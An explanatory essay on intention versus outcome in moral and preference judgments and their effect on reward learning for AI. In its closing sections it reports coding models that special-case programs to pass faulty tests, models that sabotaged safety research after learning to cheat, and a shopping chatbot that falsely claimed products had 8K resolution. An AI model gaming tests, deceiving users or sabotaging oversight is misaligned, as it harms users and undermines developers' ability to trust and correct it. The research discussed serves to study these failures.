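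Before each judgment in a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students listed either thoughts or actions that God would want or not want from them (Yasawans also did this for their ancestors' spirits). After listing thoughts, Yasawans punished failed attempts 0.65 points more than accidents. After listing actions, they punished the two about equally and rated accidents as worse behaviour. The exercise made no clear difference to the Canadians' judgments. The groups compared were small, but it seems that a few minutes of thinking about thoughts can change which of the two harms Yasawans punish more.

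### Kinship and the kind of harm

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (2020), tried to explain why the ten societies differed. They scored each society on nine practices that bind people to their relatives, including cousin marriage, clans and shared ownership of land. People in societies with higher scores gave less weight to intention. For each standard deviation increase in the kinship score, the effect of intention shrank by about half a standard deviation for theft, 0.30 for hitting and 0.22 for poisoning. It did not shrink reliably for food taboos.

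Part of their explanation is that judging a killing only by the death helps keep the peace, because it leaves clans less to fight about. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans can agree that someone is dead, but they are unlikely to agree on whether the killer meant it, because each will side with its own member.

Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability, under which an offender faces the same penalty whatever he intended. The ethnographies had enough information on only 38 societies. Of these, 16 clearly had such rules, mostly for deaths; 12 clearly did not; and 10 fell in between.

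The evidence for a link with kinship is suggestive at best. The link was not statistically significant in the ethnographies, and the experimental data cover only ten societies. The two with the weakest kinship, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, also differ from the rest in schooling, courts and much else. Curtin and colleagues report a gap between judgments of deliberate and accidental harm of 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa, 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea and 1.35 in Los Angeles. Their description of people in the first two societies as judging both kinds of harm about equally therefore fits Yasawa much better than the Sursurunga.

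Barrett and Saxe think it is a mistake to rank whole societies in this way, because people everywhere consider intention for some wrongs and ignore it for others. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings failed crops and the deaths of children, even if the couple didn't know they were related. But Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well. Someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident apologises and pays for it, but someone who does so on purpose has to face a village assembly. Americans, too, largely ignore intention when they judge someone for speeding.

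In the data from the ten societies, the weight people gave to intention varied about as much between kinds of harm as between societies.

### Children, older people and distracted people

The weight people give to intention also changes with age. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, told stories to 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. In one, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror. In another, Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but misses, and the ball lands in the box. The children said whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished. The table counts only the first question each child answered, so that earlier answers could not influence it.

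| Story | Called the child naughty | Wanted the child punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | 34% | 53% |
| Attempted harm | 77% | 56% |

Children therefore gave outcomes more weight in punishment than in judgments of naughtiness, as adults do with punishment and wrongness. To measure this by age, Cushman and colleagues added the two gaps, 19 and 21 points in the table. Four-year-olds showed no difference, but the total was 26 points at age five and rose steadily to 46 at eight. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to judge naughtiness by intention, and that judging this way later restrains their wish to punish accidents.

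The youngest children may understand more than their answers to these stories show. Cushman and colleagues discarded 28% of the four-year-olds' responses because the children got basic facts wrong, such as whether the boy had wanted to break the mirror. According to *Preschoolers Focus on Others’ Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds who watched puppet shows already based their judgments of niceness and punishment on intention.

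In old age, people again give more weight to outcomes. Kupfer et al. report that people between about 60 and 90 condemn accidental harm more than younger adults do, and are more likely to call it negligent. The mental load of doing another task while judging also makes people condemn accidental harm more harshly, though they can still tell it was accidental. It doesn't change their judgments of failed attempts.

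### Too costly to consider, or careless?

Kupfer et al. explain these patterns by proposing that people work out what someone intended when a more accurate judgment is worth the effort and risk, and otherwise go by what happened. The risk is that voicing a theory about someone's intentions can start a quarrel. A distracted person has little attention to spare, and a villager who can't change neighbours gains less from knowing their motives. Once people consider intention, they can also give it more or less weight, for instance by accepting a relative's excuse more readily than a stranger's.

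A rival view is that these judges do consider the person's mind, but care more about carelessness than about malice. Children condemn an accident more if the person took no care, and older people see more negligence in the same accident. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in the well, whatever the label on the bottle. Kneer and Machery, and Nobes and colleagues, found that much of the effect of outcomes on Western adults' judgments comes from perceived negligence. If the rival view is right, the same would be true of these other judges.

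The second view explains older people's judgments well, but it doesn't clearly explain why distraction would make anyone stricter about precautions. The cost-benefit account explains both findings, but it may be too flexible. Unless researchers measure the costs and benefits separately from the judgments, they can make it fit almost any pattern. In a better test, researchers would tell participants exactly what precautions the person took. If older or distracted participants still condemned the accident more than others did, carelessness could not be the whole reason.

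### Harm from a machine

People also weigh intention differently depending on whom they are judging. Kupfer et al. describe an American experiment in which strong partisans learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. They reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer supported the other party. Machines are a more extreme case, because people may doubt that a machine has intentions at all.

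For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues wrote dozens of scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether a human or a machine acted. They randomly assigned 5,904 Americans to one version or the other. Participants were harder on the machine when a self-driving car had an accident, and harder on the human for plagiarism, misuse of a national flag and biased hiring. The researchers conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

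The conclusion comes from a statistical model that predicts how wrong people find an act from how much harm and how much intention they see in it. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes the relation for each kind of agent, which in simplified form is:

wrongness of a machine's act ≈ a + b × harm

wrongness of a human's act ≈ c + d × harm × intention

The letters a to d stand for constants that the researchers estimate from the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm and intention run from 0 to 1, that a and c are 0, that b is 0.5 and that d is 1. An act with a harm of 0.8 then gets these scores:

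| | Perceived intention | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Deliberate act | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

In many of their scenarios, though not all, Hidalgo and colleagues found that people excused the human but not the machine for an accident, and condemned the human more than the machine for a deliberate act. They also found that people rated humans' level of intention as either very high or very low, but rated most machines' in between.

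The slogan is simpler than the model, in which harm also matters when people judge humans. Multiplying intent by harm is also doubtful, because it implies that a human who tries to hurt someone and causes no harm has done nothing worse than one who meant no harm. Cushman found instead that intent added about the same amount to blame whether or not anyone was hurt. But he varied intent and harm within the same story, while Hidalgo and colleagues compared ratings across scenarios about cars, flags and job applicants, which differ in many other ways.

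The model may also underestimate how much people care about a machine's intentions. If nearly everyone gives machines a middling score for intention, random noise makes up more of the variation in those scores, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Hidalgo and colleagues use their principle to explain an earlier experiment about a runaway mine train. A repairman or a repair robot can let the train kill four miners or switch it to a track where it will kill one. People blamed the repairman for switching the train and the robot for not switching it, so people seemed to expect the robot to have no omission bias. But when Hidalgo's team repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

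### Machines that plan

If people ignore machines' intentions because they don't think machines have any, they should pay more attention to the intentions of a machine that seems to have a mind. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested this in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?* (2022) by varying how much agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel) people saw in the machine. People judged machines more the way they judge humans when they saw more agency in them, but not when they saw more experience.

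This suggests that the contrast between humans and machines is not permanent. Hidalgo and colleagues published their book before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People who now hand whole tasks to AI agents may see more agency in them and care more about what the agents were trying to do.

*Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (Merz and Terrucha, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt the contrast. The study used the trembling hand game, in which a player's choice of die reveals an intention and the roll decides the outcome, with either a human or an AI as the decision-maker. In the preliminary results, punishment of both depended mostly on the outcome, and intentions had only a marginal effect on punishment of human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintended, people did not punish the AI significantly more or less than the human.

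So the slogan holds for machines but not for humans. Hidalgo and colleagues' model also predicts that people will judge a machine more harshly than a human after an accident, but Merz and Terrucha did not find this. However, Hidalgo and colleagues modelled judgments of moral wrongness, which usually depend mainly on intention, while Merz and Terrucha measured punishment in a game in which outcomes had strongly affected punishment even between humans. A direct test would ask people about both wrongness and punishment for the same acts by a human and an AI.

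### Who does the labelling

This matters when an evaluator compares two trajectories to produce a preference label. Suppose one contains an accidental harm, in which an AI agent checks a folder, reasonably concludes that nobody needs it, and deletes a customer's only copy of a file. The other contains an attempted harm, in which the agent tries to delete a file it has been told to keep, but lacks permission, so the file survives.

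If evaluators judged the agent as they judge people, most North Americans in McNamara and colleagues' study would probably prefer the first trajectory, the accident, and many Yasawans would prefer the second, the failed attempt. Suppose that 70% of one company's evaluators put intention first and 30% put outcomes first, and that the proportions are reversed at another company. Then 70% of the first company's labels will favour the accident, and 70% of the second company's will favour the failed attempt. Systems trained on the two sets of labels would learn opposite preferences about the same behaviour, even though no evaluator made a mistake.

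How evaluators think of the system also affects their labels. An evaluator who sees it as a tool may look only at whether the file survived, while one who sees it as an agent with plans may be alarmed that it tried to delete a file it had been told to keep. A developer could therefore change the labels by describing the system differently, without changing its behavior. Evaluators who work quickly or under strain may also judge accidents more harshly, as people under mental load do.

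None of these researchers studied people who label AI behaviour for a living, so the size of these effects in practice is unknown. Written instructions could reduce them, for example by asking evaluators to note what the agent was trying to do before they choose. The Yasawan experiment suggests that such a prompt can shift people who normally put outcomes first. But the prompt will help only if the trajectory contains some evidence of the agent's intention.

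## The lottery ticket that won: preference labels based on outcomes

Once evaluators have compared enough pairs of trajectories, a developer infers a reward from their choices. The developer usually assumes that the evaluators have some reward in mind, assumes a rule that links it to their choices, and searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. The rule matters because the labels don't show whether an evaluator judged what the agent decided or how things turned out.

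The standard rule is about how things turned out. It assumes that evaluators tend to prefer the trajectory with the larger partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected along it:

P(first preferred) = logistic(partial return of first − partial return of second)

The logistic function is 1/(1 + e^−x). A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%, so evaluators make fewer mistakes as the difference grows.

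Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this rule can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins. They propose that evaluators prefer the trajectory with less regret:

regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

- s is the situation at a given step, and a is the action the agent takes in it.
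- Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect, on average, from taking action a in situation s and making the best possible choices afterwards.
- V*(s) is the total reward to expect, on average, from making the best possible choices from situation s onwards, including this one.

The difference is 0 if the agent took the best action available, and positive if it took a worse one. Because Q* is an average over everything that might happen next, an action has the same regret whether it turns out well or badly. The rule for choices is otherwise the same as before, except that less is better:

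P(first preferred) = logistic(regret of second − regret of first)

### Buying the ticket

Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of paying 10. It pays back 0.1 on average, so the value of buying it is Q* = −0.9. Not buying is the best choice and is worth 0, so V* = 0 and the regret of buying is 0.9. The table shows how likely an evaluator is to prefer buying the ticket to not buying it.

| Result of the purchase | Partial return | Chance of preferring it, by partial return | Regret | Chance of preferring it, by regret |
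|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket wins | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| The ticket loses | −1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

An evaluator who goes by partial return will almost always approve of the winning purchase, much as people rate a risky operation more highly when the patient survives. By regret, the draw makes no difference. (The exact probabilities depend on the units. If we counted in cents, the 0.29 would be practically zero.)

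Knox and colleagues don't claim that everybody judges by regret. They suspect that people can express either kind of preference, and that training or the design of the labelling task can influence which kind they express.

### What a developer can learn from the labels

Knox and colleagues also asked which rule they would want evaluators to follow. They call a rule identifiable if unlimited labels that follow it contain enough information to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the hidden one. They prove that regret is always identifiable, because the unbeaten trajectories are exactly those with zero regret, so the labels reveal the best action in every situation. They also prove that partial return is not always identifiable, and one of those proofs relies on outcomes that depend on chance.

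An agent can choose a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. But evaluators who always prefer the larger partial return give the same labels in both cases. They prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so a developer can't tell from their labels whether the agent should gamble. Evaluators who judge by regret prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if the agent loses, and the safe option when the prize is 9, even if the agent wins.

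This proof requires evaluators who never make mistakes. If they make mistakes as often as the logistic rule predicts, their error rate depends on the size of the prize. They would choose the safe option over a win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 59,900 if it were 11. In principle a developer could detect the difference, but only with tens of thousands of comparisons of the same two trajectories.

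Partial return can also fail when luck plays no part. A robot that loses a point at every step until it reaches its goal should hurry, while one that gains a point at every step should never arrive. Adding two points to every step turns the first reward into the second, but if two trajectories have the same number of steps, it raises both totals equally and leaves the labels unchanged. And if each trajectory is a single step, the labels don't show how much future rewards should count compared with immediate ones. Knox and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on single-step trajectories.

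These results favour regret only if evaluators can apply it. To judge the ticket by regret, they need to know the odds, and in a longer task they also need to know what the agent could have achieved with better choices. For example, a novice watching a chess game can see who won but can't tell which move was the mistake.

### The delivery van

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid with coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move takes away one or two points, depending on the road. The workers then compared pairs of short trips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

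Regret predicted these choices better than partial return, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62. The loss is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability that a rule gives to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Regret gave a typical choice a probability of about 57% and partial return about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewards fitted with the regret rule also produced near-perfect driving more often when there were few labels, though both rules produced it when there were many.

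But no move in this game depended on chance, so the experiment did not test luck. Without chance, regret differs from partial return only because it also counts how good the van's position is at the start and end of the trip. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The data from the van show that people look ahead in this way, but not whether they would disapprove of buying a lottery ticket that happened to win.

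Developers' success with partial return is surprising if it describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If evaluators judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the fitted "reward" for each action will be close to its negative regret, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for any other. An agent that maximises this number still behaves as well as possible, provided the fit is exact. Knox and colleagues think this can explain the training of ChatGPT and similar systems. If so, developers may have been rewarding good decisions while believing that they were rewarding good results.

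### Asking evaluators to judge decisions

Instead of finding the rule that fits people best, a developer could try to make people follow the rule that the training method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the van:

- They displayed each trip's partial return or regret beside it. This is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the reward already.
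- They trained people to work out one of the two quantities and to choose by it.
- They changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how many labels matched each rule, first from people whom nobody had steered and then from people steered towards that rule.

| Method | Matched partial return, unsteered and steered | Matched regret, unsteered and steered |
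|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 49% and 75% | 56% and 76% |
| Training | 54% and 76% | 69% and 75% |
| Changing the question | 55% and 65% | 70% and 69% |

Showing people the number and training them both worked, but asking about decision-making changed almost nothing, perhaps partly because unsteered labels already matched regret fairly well. The people Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained to use regret also agreed more with the rule they were taught than those trained to use partial return, at 6.3 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Training in partial return, which is easier to calculate, carried over to a new game about a spaceship, but training in regret did not, perhaps because learning a hard rule and then a second game was tiring.

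In these games too, the result of every move was certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They compared regret with a rule that, like regret, values the van's final position but gives credit for a lucky exit from a tunnel. Unsteered labels matched the luck-sensitive rule 68% of the time and regret 66% of the time. When the question was about decision-making, the match with regret fell to 61%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

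This experiment had only ten people per question, so its results are weak evidence. The two rules also make the same prediction whenever neither van enters a tunnel, so we should expect their scores to be similar. But this is the only one of these experiments that tests luck, and it provides no evidence that people ignore luck, or that a developer can make them ignore it by asking about decisions.

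Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label. Labels based on partial return would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and labels based on regret would show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### When luck averages out

Luck in some labels or rewards may not matter, because training uses so many of them. Suppose a developer skips the comparisons and scores each ticket by its result, which is either 9 or −1. After 100 tickets, the average score will nearly always be within 0.2 of the true value of −0.9. An occasional win raises the average, but not by enough to make buying look worthwhile. In this sense luck is noise rather than bias, because its effect on the average shrinks as results accumulate. An agent trained on enough results will stop buying tickets, even if nobody judges whether buying them was a good decision.

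A court can't defend its sentences for drunk driving by saying they are right on average, because it sentences Peter once, for one drive, and must be fair to him. A developer who wants a careful driving system doesn't have to be fair to each drive. If one drunk drive in a thousand kills someone, a large enough sample will include deaths, and the average outcome will reflect the risk of all the drunk drives, including those that killed no one.

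Preference labels can also be useful when many of them are wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from those a noiseless evaluator would have given. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely, perhaps because it takes more samples to average out the noise. However, these errors came from the logistic rule, under which the better option always wins more than half of its comparisons, so with enough labels the majority will be right.

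### When luck does not average out

The majority can be wrong when disasters are rare. Suppose that an act gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 1,000 in the other 1%. An AI agent that saves time by changing a database without a backup might be in this position. On average, the act is worth:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Now suppose that each evaluator sees one result, compares it with doing nothing, and always prefers the better of the two. The act will win 99% of these comparisons. If the developer fits a single number r to the act, with doing nothing at 0, the best fit is the number that predicts this percentage:

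logistic(r) = 0.99, so r = ln(0.99/0.01) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6

The fitted reward favours an act that does great harm on average. More labels will make the estimate of 4.6 more precise but no closer to −9.01. If the evaluators made mistakes as often as the logistic rule predicts, they would prefer the act 72% of the time, and the fitted reward would fall only to about 1.

A preference label doesn't record how much better one result is than another. An evaluator who sees the disaster can only prefer doing nothing, and would give the same label if the act had lost a single point. Numerical scores avoid this problem because a score of −1,000 would outweigh the gains.

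Fitting the reward to both the act and its result would not be enough. The developer would learn that the usual result is better than doing nothing and that the disaster is worse, but not by how much. The act is worth doing only if the disaster does less than 99 units of harm, and labels from evaluators who make no mistakes are consistent with harm above or below that threshold.

Another remedy is to show each evaluator many results of the act. If each saw 100 results, 63% of them would see at least one disaster and reject the act, so the majority would be right. Sixty-nine results each would be enough for a majority. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) tests a version of this idea in which simulated evaluators compare a robot's possible moves among pedestrians by their whole range of outcomes. The fitted reward led to better choices when the method correctly assumed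 how the evaluators treated risk, so a developer who shows people a range of outcomes also has to know whether they give small chances too much weight.

Errors that follow a pattern don't average out either. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers evaluators who make mistakes about particular kinds of behaviour, for instance because they miss a barely visible detail. Such mistakes are much harder for existing methods to filter out than random ones. Evaluators who are too harsh on machines' accidents or too lenient about omissions would make mistakes of this kind, and collecting more of their labels would only repeat the mistakes.

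### Feedback with hindsight

Judging by outcomes seems to introduce errors that developers may be able to tolerate, but evaluators who don't know the consequences can do worse, because they reward whatever sounds promising. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate approval depends on how evaluators expect things to turn out, and that an AI system can learn to manipulate those expectations.

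The experiment used a simulated online shop where the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer couldn't and had to ask. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. A chatbot trained on immediate approval said that two of them had it, while one trained with hindsight said that none did.

For the training with hindsight, Liang and colleagues showed the evaluator a simulation of what happened after the conversation, including whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A language model both served as the evaluator and simulated the consequences. Liang and colleagues then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each chatbot.

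| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate approval | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the purchase was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

(A purchase without the required feature had a value of −1, no purchase had a value of 0, and the cheapest suitable product had a value of 1. "Regretted" has its everyday meaning here, as buyers could choose to return the product.)

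The two groups were about equally satisfied when the conversation ended. Ratings collected then would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, although its customers did far better.

This is good evidence against relying on immediate approval, but weaker evidence for judging by outcomes. The chatbot's table showed whether a television had 8K resolution, so luck played no part, and a disappointed customer is reliable evidence that the chatbot lied or left something out. An evaluator who could see the table would have caught the lie without waiting for the purchase. Liang and colleagues compared people who knew the consequences with people who knew very little, not with people who could judge the advice itself.

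Luck would matter more if the table didn't give the resolution, as it didn't for some features in the training data. A chatbot that guessed "8K" and was right by chance would please its customer in hindsight, while one that admitted it didn't know might lose the sale. Simulation can reduce this problem because a developer can run the same conversation many times and average the results. Liang and colleagues' theory uses such an average. Their simulator can make mistakes, but as long as it doesn't see the conversation, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the simulator too optimistic.

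In the test with people, hindsight also missed one kind of error. Buyers learned whether they had chosen well, but those who bought nothing learned nothing more. So if a chatbot had wrongly talked a customer out of a suitable television, the customer's satisfaction would not have fallen afterwards.

### Rewards as messages

All these methods treat a reward as an amount for the agent to collect, but people who give rewards may mean something else by them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, asked 39 people to help train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping in the garden. Participants saw 24 dogs make one move each, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats.

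The path runs up the left side of a three-by-three grid and along the top, and the garden fills the other four squares. Suppose a teacher gives 1 point for each correct move and takes away 1 for each wrong one. A dog that follows the path straight to the house earns 4 points for four correct moves. A dog that goes up twice, turns right, walks down through the garden and comes out again at the start makes four correct moves and two wrong ones. It earns 2 points and can then do another lap, so a dog that wanted as many points as possible would keep walking in circles.

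Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that rewarded some kind of going round in circles. The lap described above earned an average of 1.2 points. Ho and colleagues got almost the same result when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) and when it offered only praise and scolding (35 of 40). In later experiments, people trained learners that actually maximised their rewards. Ho and colleagues conclude from all the experiments that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as messages.

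The dogs' teachers gave feedback that makes sense as a message, so they were not being careless. A learner that takes each reward to mean "that was the right move" will go straight to the house. Sixteen of the teachers seem to have been sending a simpler message, since they rewarded nearly any step on the path, including steps in the wrong direction.

Regret is close to the first kind of message because it measures whether each move was the right one, but it gives the best move 0 instead of a positive number, so no lap can earn anything. If a developer fits such a reward imperfectly and some moves come out above 0, laps can earn reward again. Knox and colleagues found in 2023 that the damage from these errors depends on the most reward an agent can collect by returning to where it started.

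The size of a punishment can also mislead a learner. Sarin and colleagues found that people expect even a harmless punishment to work if it gets the message across. People may therefore give a small penalty for something they think is very wrong and trust the learner to understand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

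An evaluator might forgive the AI agent that accidentally deleted a customer's only copy of a file, but still mark the trajectory down to teach it to look for a second copy next time. A system that only maximises reward receives the lower score without the reason, so it might learn to look for copies, or it might learn never to delete anything.

### What regret leaves out

Evaluators who judge decisions by regret ignore luck in how an act turns out, but they also ignore what the agent believed. Suppose Jenny, in the welding class, thinks there is a 1% chance of burning her partner's hand, when the real chance is 80%. A classmate thinks the chance is 80%, when it is really 1%, and welds anyway. If a burn counts as −10 and nothing else matters, there are at least three ways to score them.

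| Basis of the score | Jenny | Her classmate |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | −10 or 0 | −10 or 0 |
| The true risk | −8 | −0.1 |
| The risk the agent believed in | −0.1 | −8 |

Regret uses the true risk, because Q* is an average over what would really happen. It therefore excludes luck in the result, but an agent can still have high regret through the bad luck of having inaccurate information. If not welding counts as 0, Jenny's regret is 8 and her classmate's is 0.1. Yet Cushman found that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what the agent believed, so most people would probably say that the classmate did something much worse than Jenny did.

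For some purposes, the true risk is the right basis for a score. A developer who wants a safe welding robot has to discourage welds with an 80% risk of injury, whatever the robot believed. An agent can also improve a score based on belief by not finding out about risks. To prevent this, an evaluator would have to ask what Jenny should have believed, which is a question about negligence. If a careful student would have put the risk at 50%, Jenny's score would be −5. None of these scores measures whether she wanted her partner to get burned.

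### Agents with the same observed history

A cleverer formula can't supply what the record leaves out. A reward function takes some description of what happened and returns a number. Let h be everything that an evaluator or a program can observe about an agent, from its first action to its last. If two agents have the same observed history, then

h₁ = h₂, so R(h₁) = R(h₂)

for any reward function R, because a function can't return two different numbers for the same input. This applies to partial return and to regret, which depend only on situations and actions. It also applies to a reward that takes the whole history into account at once.

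Suppose ten agents delete the same file after the same steps. Nine thought nobody needed it, and the tenth meant to do damage. An evaluator who could read their minds might score the nine at 0 and the tenth at −10. A reward based on the observed history has to give all ten the same score, and the one that fits best on average is −1, which is too harsh on the nine and far too lenient on the tenth. Collecting more examples would not fix this, because the best fit would still be −1.

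The limit applies only while the histories match, and agents with different aims usually behave differently sooner or later. A developer can try to make them do so with a test. Suppose someone warns both Jenny and a student who wants to cause a burn that heat will travel down the metal. Jenny should stop, but the other student has no reason to. Their histories then differ, so their rewards can differ too. The test fails if the second student realises that the warning is a test and stops as well.

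Otherwise, the record must include some evidence, m, of the agent's mental history. The reward then becomes R(h, m), which can differ between two agents who did exactly the same things. For an AI system, m might include the reasoning it writes before acting, or measurements of its internal activity. Such evidence helps only if it reflects what produced the behaviour, and a system rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to write whatever evaluators like to read.

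## The coding model with honest answers and suspect reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like evidence of the thinking that led to the answer, which a record of actions lacks. Developers often train a model on its reasoning and answer together, so if an evaluator labels only the answer, training also reinforces reasoning that nobody has judged.

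In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner showed that this can go wrong even when every label is correct. They studied reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task while defeating its purpose. Anthropic defines the term similarly, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that some researchers apply it to behaviour that was never tested against a reward used in training. One dataset includes a nature "haiku" that begins "Tree tree tree tree tree", written for a user who had promised to count the nature words. Azarbal and colleagues count a model as cheating when it writes a program that treats one input as a special case to pass a faulty test.

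### Honest answers, more cheating

They gave GPT-4o mini simple programming problems along with some tests, at least one of which was wrong. One problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expects the answer 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. An honest program returns 0 and fails. The experiment had three steps:

1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special cases. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
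2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, which left 146 examples.
3. They deleted the instruction and trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.

After training, the model cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When the instruction stayed in place during training, the model cheated less than it had before training.

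The reasoning probably explains this result. About half of the 146 traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed the error, considered a workaround, and wrote the correct program. Azarbal and colleagues trained the model on such traces without the instruction, which taught it to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to. On new problems, that thinking apparently sometimes led it to cheat.

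Anthropic had tried something related, training models on documents that discuss reward hacking but contain no demonstrations of it. Models trained on documents about a model that often cheats became more likely to cheat.

Luck played no part here, unlike in the lottery ticket case. The answers were honest, and an evaluator who approved them judged them correctly. But training strengthened everything in the trace, including the parts the evaluator would have disliked.

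### Objections and replies

Among other objections, readers of the study said that the labels might contain errors, because another language model had done most of the checking. The researchers replied that with only 146 examples, they could read many of them by hand. They had also searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and removed two or three cheating answers that the checker had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed to identify the cheating one.

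More seriously, the researchers didn't train a model on the answers alone, so they can't rule out that something in the programs themselves passed on the tendency to cheat. They agreed that this test would be valuable. They had partial evidence against one version of the worry, in which a model passes on a trait through hidden patterns that only a copy of itself can pick up. When they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o mini's examples, GPT-4o also cheated more afterwards.

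But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. A reader suggested that these models already thought about cheating, so they mainly learned to give honest answers in the end. That seems plausible, and it limits the finding to models that seldom cheat at first. The researchers replied that every model still cheated more when they deleted the instruction than when they kept it.

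Another reader disputed the most striking comparison, in which training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheating answers with it. The reader argued that a model that sees the instruction beside every cheating answer may learn to cheat only when told to. Training on the cheating answers in this way is therefore a poor way to train a model to cheat, and it is less impressive that training on honest answers came close.

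The most interesting objection concerns what training reinforced. Turner took the result as support for the general idea that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a comment on the study, separates two claims. The first is that the reasoning a model writes before its answer affects how it behaves later. The second is that its later behavior depends on what actually caused it to write those words. The experiment tests only the first, because training makes the same words more likely by whatever change is easiest, which may not strengthen the process that originally produced them. The commenter thinks the second claim is probably largely true, but less certain than the first.

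The experiment's design strengthens this objection. Before training, the researchers deleted the instruction to pass the tests, which had presumably caused much of the suspect reasoning, so the model had to learn to write the same words for some other reason. When GPT-4o learned from GPT-4o mini's text, the original cause was in a different model.

Azarbal and colleagues don't think their method explains why today's leading models cheat. They confirmed the effect only in this one kind of coding task.

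### Cheating with permission

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result from the company's own training environments. They rewarded models for passing coding tests, which the models could cheat on. The models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that described cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

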